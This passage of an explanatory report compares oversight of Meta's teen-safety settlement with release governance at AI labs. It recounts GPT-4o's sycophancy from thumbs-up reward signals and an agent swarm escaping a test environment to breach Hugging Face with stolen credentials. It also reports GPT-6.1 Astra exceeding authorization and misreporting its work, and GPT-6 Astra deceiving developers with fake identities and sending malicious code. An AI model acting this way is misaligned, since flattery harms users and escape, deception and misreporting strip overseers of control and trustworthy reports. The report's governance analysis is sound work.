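One term of the agreement changes ranking by requiring Meta to let teens choose a "non-personalized feed" by late December 2026. This feed shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. In earlier experiments, such feeds reduced time spent but could show more unreliable content. The agreement lets Meta keep moderating the feed where integrity or security reasonably requires it, so some demotions could remain.

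Few people turned on Instagram's earlier optional settings, so the agreement requires Meta to ask teens to choose between the chronological and personalized feeds. Meta must ask within ten days of identifying a new teen account and every 90 days after that, unless the teen turns off the reminders, and it may not preselect either answer. A parent who supervises the account can also impose the chronological feed, and the teen then needs permission to switch back. A teen who never answers keeps the personalized feed.

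The judgment also requires Meta to hide like counts from teens by default and to stop them from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Instagram staff proposed both changes unsuccessfully in 2020. Meta will now adopt them, but only for teens in the places that settled. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) relays the objection that some of the platform changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them. Meta's consent therefore mattered a good deal to the states.

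An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps these promises. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together, with a dispute process if they disagree. They had until about October 26, 2026, to choose. The available accounts of the agreement date from August and September, so they do not show whether the two sides met that deadline or whom they chose.

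*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes terms that give the auditor access to Meta's staff, systems, "raw data," and "internal documents and communications." Meta may withhold privileged material but must describe what it withheld and why. Until now, outsiders have usually needed a leak or a lawsuit to see internal data and documents like these.

The auditor reports once a year. If a report identifies a material weakness, Meta has to write a corrective plan, get the auditor's approval and start work within 90 days. Other recommendations are "non-binding." The auditor can also take concerns straight to the states, which could be faster than the formal schedule. Under that schedule, Meta might not start fixing a problem that began on the first day of a reporting year until 18 months later, after 12 months for the period to end, three for the final report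 and three to begin the repair.

The public will see only a summary of each report, which must describe any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. Facebook usually disclosed less than that about its own researchers' proposals. Allen, who later cofounded the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent verification was important but that the states apparently had to keep the full reports confidential.

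The agreement leaves other gaps. It bars Meta from making misleading claims about how well its teen safety features work, but excludes that ban from the audit. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor leaves after the fifth report. Meta also announced that it would set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed documents, so the states may be unable to enforce that promise.

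Still, Swift (2026) reported for MLex that whistleblowers and others considered the auditor a key part of the deal. New Mexico had won its case before a jury, but the order its court issued that August did not include comparable enforcement terms.

### A say before launch

| Position | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What they can see | What they can stop | Who reads their reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
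| Privacy compliance officers, 2019 order | Company, with the privacy committee's approval | Company, with the committee's consent | The company's privacy reviews | No veto of their own | Chief executive and assessor; FTC on request |
| Privacy assessor, 2019 order | Company, with the committee's and FTC's approval | Company, with the committee's consent | Relevant material that is not privileged | Nothing | Privacy committee, FTC and Justice Department |
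| Head of compliance, EU act | Company | Company, with the management body's approval | The company's work on risks | Nothing | Management body |
| Auditor, EU act | Company | No special protection | Relevant data and premises | Nothing | Commission; public, with confidential parts removed |
| Auditor, 2026 judgment | Meta and the states jointly | Term runs through the fifth report | Relevant data, staff and documents that are not privileged | An inadequate corrective plan | Meta and the states; public gets a summary |

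People in these positions have better access and more security than integrity researchers did, and most of them can reach someone outside the company. But none of them can hold back a product. The company itself conducts the two reviews required before launch, for privacy in the United States and for critical risks in the EU. It could do both carefully, document a serious danger and launch anyway. It would then have to defend that record to a regulator, which may deter an executive but does not give a safety reviewer authority over the launch.

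Chopra's objection about paperwork applies most strongly to rules a company can satisfy by explaining itself, and the 2026 judgment contains one. Meta has to interrupt teens with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use and give the auditor data on whether the pauses work. If the pauses don't work, Meta can still earn a presumption of compliance by documenting an assessment and its reasons for changing nothing.

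Other terms in the same judgment set results that an auditor can measure. Within a year, the commercial age checks that Meta uses must mistake no more than 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15 for adults. Meta must also decide at least 90 percent of teens' reports of harmful content in English or Spanish within six hours. The judgment sets no such number for what the personalized feed may show a teen, so the auditor will have much less to report about ranking than about age checks.

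In 2023, the FTC proposed forbidding Meta to release any new or modified product, service or feature until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. In *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, the law firm Kelley Drye called the provision extraordinary and objected that it would make the assessor "the master of all new launches." The provision would indeed be blunt. A gap in how Meta deletes old data could delay an unrelated safety feature for teens, while a harmful ranking change could go ahead if the privacy program had no material gaps.

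Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the order. A judge dismissed its challenge, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking a judge to reject Meta's request (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). By then five years had passed since the end of the period Protiviti examined, and Meta could still launch products without the assessor's approval.

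## 2023 to 2026: safety findings and release decisions at AI labs

AI labs have not needed outside approval for most of their release decisions. One decision, which OpenAI described in unusual detail, closely resembles the disputes over Facebook's feed. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, but they also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

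### How thumbs-up clicks entered training

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it updates a model. Engineers first train it on examples of ideal answers. The model then answers a set of prompts, several "reward signals" rate the answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the company decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

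Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, but users give a thumbs-up to 50 percent of candid answers and 90 percent of flattering ones. If the thumbs-up rate is added with a weight of 0.25, the candid answer totals 0.925 and the flattering one 0.825. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer totals 1.5 and the candid one 1.3, so training pushes the model toward flattery. The totals are equal at a weight of 0.5. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

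OpenAI's early assessment was that several updates, including the thumbs-up signal, fresher data and changes to memory, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Each update had looked beneficial by itself.

### Why the update shipped

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the updated model's skills and personality, had experienced staff chat with it, tested it for safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

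OpenAI's update to GPT-4o generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call" without naming the person who decided.

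*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, gave a more critical account. It reported that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, and that the team responsible for the model's behavior had found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. That warning was clearer than the one OpenAI described.

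They also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that a newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal at the time was to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Two months earlier OpenAI had written, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks. A daily-user target differs from those measures, but it gives managers a similar reason to resist a change that makes the chatbot less appealing. The target came too late to explain the April launch.

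OpenAI watched early usage for two days after the launch. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. If the testers were in effect proposing to withhold the update, OpenAI adopted their proposal only a few days late, while Facebook took almost three years to act on the first warning about angry reactions.

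OpenAI also changed its launch rules. It had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress, but now it promised to treat those problems, along with unreliability and bad personality traits, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would publish known limitations even for small updates. The new rules gave testers more leverage but did not specify who would settle a disagreement about whether a tester's unease was serious enough to block a launch.

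### The comparison with Facebook's weights

OpenAI and Facebook both gave weight to users' immediate reactions, then relied on short tests that measured the same kind of reaction. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had fallen short and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. In a passage reposted in a 2025 thread with the same title on its user forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Facebook's integrity staff had made much the same complaint about comments and shares.

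But a thumbs-up is an explicit judgment of quality, whereas an angry comment on Facebook shows only that someone reacted, so the new signal was closer to Facebook's "worth your time" surveys, which integrity staff hoped would correct for engagement. OpenAI's experience is a warning about that remedy too, because people can sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them.

Sycophancy should also be easier to detect in a test than the harm from an election rumor, which makes the lack of a test for it harder to excuse. If a chatbot encourages someone in the test group to make a reckless decision, the harm falls first on that person, so a company that measures the right thing can compare the group with other users. A rumor that damages an election affects both groups, so the same comparison can miss the harm.

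Facebook could undo its mistake by lowering a weight in its value model, which would reorder everyone's feed almost at once. OpenAI had already trained the thumbs-up signal into its model, where no single number controlled it, so it had to go back to an older version and was lucky to still have one that users liked.

### The promise of computing power

Safety researchers at AI labs need computing power to run experiments, so whoever allocates it influences what they can learn. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever led it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years.

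The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of what OpenAI had already secured. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20. If the company's total later grew to 1,000, those 20 units would be only 2 percent of it.

Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to people familiar with the superalignment team's work, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its computing budget never came close to 20 percent. If these sources are right, OpenAI kept only a weaker version of its promise. Meta limited how much the work of its team for suspicious advertisers could cost, while OpenAI appeared to guarantee the superalignment team a minimum amount of computing power. That guarantee meant little because the team still needed approval to use the computing power.

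Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI dismantled the team and that, within weeks, Altman announced a new safety committee that he would help lead.

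About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months before August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September. She had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Chris Cox had filled a somewhat similar role at Facebook, where integrity researchers lost their main advocate when he left.

OpenAI repeatedly reorganized its safety work. It created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The technology news site TNW reported that later in 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company folded safety into its research organization. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the preparedness team, which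 assessed whether models could cause catastrophes.

OpenAI denied this last report. A spokesperson said in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company still had strong leaders for biological, cyber and other risks, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. Facebook made a similar argument for integration when it dispersed its civic team in 2020. The evidence for the argument is stronger at OpenAI than it was at Facebook, because OpenAI canceled a major release a month later after the model did badly in safety tests.

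### Dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who objected internally had less protection than the teams' names might suggest. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive information.

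In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns (Platformer, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false."

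In the most disputed case, OpenAI fired three safety employees in fall 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month before the firings. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

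OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the firings to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

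Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

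Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable," meaning that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it. He said that he, Korbak and Wang lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information about OpenAI's models.

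Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing which rules OpenAI applied and what it found. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone doing valuable safety work can still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time." If so, Korbak may have had no clear rule to follow, but OpenAI may still have had a legitimate worry about what he shared.

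Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who don't know which contacts are allowed may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such contacts and to honor Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. Neither side mentioned a requirement that an independent director approve the dismissals, as Meta's board committee must approve the removal of its privacy compliance officers. The dismissals were not a response to a proposal, so none of the five outcomes fits them.

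### Whether to leave or stay

Other safety staff resigned. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril," according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

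By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, published an open letter urging safety-minded employees to leave the leading labs (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. He was also recruiting such employees for LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build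 safer AI.

Bengio conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that former colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if their companies stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if their companies continued. Benton joined METR, reasoning that the public is unlikely to demand restraint while it cannot see what the labs are doing.

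Facebook's history gives some support to staying. Employees there got the weight of angry reactions cut to zero, and no outsider could have run the tests that justified the change. Leaving can also be effective. Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar reached Congress and the courts after they left, though they had something to report only because they had worked there. Bengio's advice seems most persuasive for researchers when no release decision depends on their findings. It is weaker for those who run a test that can stop a launch, since their absence could make a dangerous release more likely.

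### A canceled model

Such a test influenced a release decision in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user had authorized and less reliable in reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

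On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether she made it. If her team proposed withholding the model, OpenAI adopted the proposal in full.

The decision was a real concession, because the news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. It also fits the rule OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o episode, that evidence of deception could block a launch. OpenAI had put good user numbers ahead of a few testers' impressions in 2025, but it sided with the testers in 2026, when they had measurements.

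The case is limited evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product that businesses would not trust with their files. A company has much less reason to cancel a release over a harm that customers don't notice, or that they even enjoy, as many enjoyed flattery.

The bar is also hard to judge, because if OpenAI requires a new model to be no worse than the last one, the result depends on how safe the last one was. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks included creating fake identities to deceive developers and sending malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets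 it had described as real.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described those findings and credited OpenAI for the cancellation and for recent pauses in developing other models. He objected that a private company should not make such decisions, because its competitors might use the delay to get ahead and the company could choose differently next time. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions while it worked on the failings. About seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), its safety report, has a separate section on one kind of deception. For customers, the effect was a delay of roughly a month from the planned launch.

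### Restricted access and removed training data

A company can also release a model but limit what people can do with it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

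The arrangement lets a hospital laboratory or a security firm do legitimate work that the safeguards might otherwise block. The restriction is somewhat inconvenient for customers, but Anthropic can still sell both versions, so it loses much less than it would by canceling the model. Anthropic made the decision. Its staff's original proposal is not public, but the restriction counts as adopted when judged by its stated purpose.

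Screening customers mainly guards against people who would misuse the model. It does little to prevent incidents like those that worried Benton, in which Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet during tests without any malicious user asking them to.

Before the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal reduced the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made by about a sixth.

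Moonshot therefore adopted a safety measure and still released a model far better at hacking than its last one. No public account shows whether the measure was all its safety staff had proposed or a weaker version. The method made sense for Moonshot because the company published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on November 4. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without Moonshot's supervision, so Moonshot cannot screen users as Anthropic does or withdraw the copies as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

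## Safety bodies and legal duties at AI labs at the end of 2026

It is unclear who at OpenAI decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy on severe risks, "OpenAI Leadership," meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision to launch or hold a model. The other leading labs also leave most release decisions to their executives.

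### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Before any launch that the framework covers, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews the evidence on how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are adequate, then recommends what to do. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster."

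That rule prevents a committee from stalling a launch indefinitely by never finishing its review. But it also means that OpenAI's advisers can't hold back a model they think is dangerous by prolonging the review, because leadership can launch it while they are still arguing. At Facebook, Eat Your Veggies let objectors stall an integrity proposal in this way.

OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published this version of the framework in April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive material. So they can often find out that leadership has overruled the group, even if the public cannot.

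The framework tracks only three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Most of the harms Facebook's integrity staff studied build up slowly, and so does the harm from a chatbot that flatters its users. OpenAI deals with such problems through other launch rules, so a researcher who finds such a problem may have no reason to take it to the advisory group.

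The Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Sam Altman left it in 2024. The committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The Associated Press reported in *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025) that the committee can halt a release, and that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a central commitment. Kolter would not tell the AP whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. An employee considering taking a concern to the committee therefore cannot judge from its record how likely it is to act.

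The best-documented use of the framework came in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "critical", the framework's highest level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release.

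OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model's development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security for OpenAI's research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was the first model it had rated critical, and GPT-6 Astra was on the market by the end of that month.

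OpenAI took this expensive precaution before it was sure of the danger. But TNW noted that the company had not said who made the August decision. Leadership may have adopted a proposal from the advisory group, or it may have acted on its own, in which case the decision is not evidence of how much leverage the group has. OpenAI was also late to revise its framework. It had expected to do so before any model reached the critical level, but it announced a rewrite only when Astra was already close.

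### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release as a result. The officer is a staff member who runs the policy and whose listed duties include approving relevant release decisions. On paper, the officer could therefore hold up a model by refusing to approve it.

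The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and it does not specify who appoints or removes the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder can refuse the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can, though he presumably also has more money at stake in the company's growth.

Anthropic sets out its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally receive a report only after the two executives have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

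Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon. If the executives conclude that the model's safeguards will prevent this, they can approve the report alone. If they conclude that the safeguards might fail but that a rival's model already offers nearly the same help, the board and the Trust have to agree. Outsiders therefore have a say in the more worrying case, but the executives decide which case applies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic can also use the reports to state publicly that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even when it proceeds.

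The Trust's main power is electing board members, which lets it influence who runs Anthropic, but it has no general right to block a model. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company, would choose their own successors and would elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their criticisms. But Anthropic can send reviewers the report up to a week after submitting it to the board, and then asks for comments within 30 days. Public criticism may therefore arrive more than a month after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes that reviews will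 eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026, could affect the Trust. Version 3.4 predates the listing and gives shareholders no role. However, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the listing, investors who want faster growth may be able to weaken a body that was meant to be free of financial interests.

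Anthropic's staff have some protection of their own. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted. Until July, all staff with regular clearance did, but Anthropic decided some of the material was too sensitive for a growing workforce. An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to at least one board member. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting improvements.

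Anthropic promises to protect people who make such reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But its reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, and an executive who approves a risky model after following every step has not breached it. The yearly outside compliance check has the same limit, since it covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes."

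### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company committed to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. The bodies it named included an AGI Safety Council, led by its cofounder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two other senior staff. The councils therefore have a decision to make and do more than advise. But their members work for the company, and the framework does not specify how Google chooses them or who can overrule them.

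Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, is simpler. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards.

| Body | Advises or decides | Who appoints its members | Who can overrule it | Known use of its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | Advises | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive or his designee | Role in the Astra slowdown unknown |
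| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Can halt a release | OpenAI Foundation's board | Presumably the full board | None made public |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Decides with the chief executive | Unspecified | Unspecified | No public refusal |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Must approve some Risk Reports and all their outside reviewers | Existing trustees | Possibly a supermajority of stockholders | Has elected directors |
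| Safety councils, Google DeepMind | Decide whether a safety case is adequate | Unspecified | Unspecified | No public refusal |

### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model (one of the most powerful AI models) and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

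The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so an engineer who took a warning there would need to rely on other laws or on the company's own promises.

SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Harm done by a chatbot to thousands of users in separate conversations would probably not meet that definition.

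OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as a document separate from the company's main safety policy, explains how OpenAI complies with California's SB 53 and European rules. For details of who approves a release, it refers readers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that gives leadership the final decision. California thus requires OpenAI to follow a published procedure but lets it choose one in which the chief executive decides.

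The compliance document also covers "harmful manipulation," such as influence operations and election interference, a risk OpenAI had removed from its main framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, because a manipulation campaign depends on how people use a model. As a result, though, a team doing work like that of Facebook's civic integrity staff is likely to have little evidence to present before a launch.

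New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed that ban.

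Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may discover that a company ignored its own framework, but a yearly audit will often come after the release in question.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty not to release a model. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. They must also report serious incidents, must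 not retaliate against staff who raise concerns with the authorities, and must usually involve independent evaluators.

They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. In its compliance document, OpenAI commits to withhold a model whose remaining risks are too high until it has reduced them enough, and to record why it considers a released model's risks acceptable. However, OpenAI itself defines acceptable risk and judges whether its models meet that definition.

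The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three state laws described here gives a regulator that power. However, a company does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model.

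### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. A June 2026 executive order invited labs to give national security agencies early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, but it did not authorize the government to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

On September 29 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of protection, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported:

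1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

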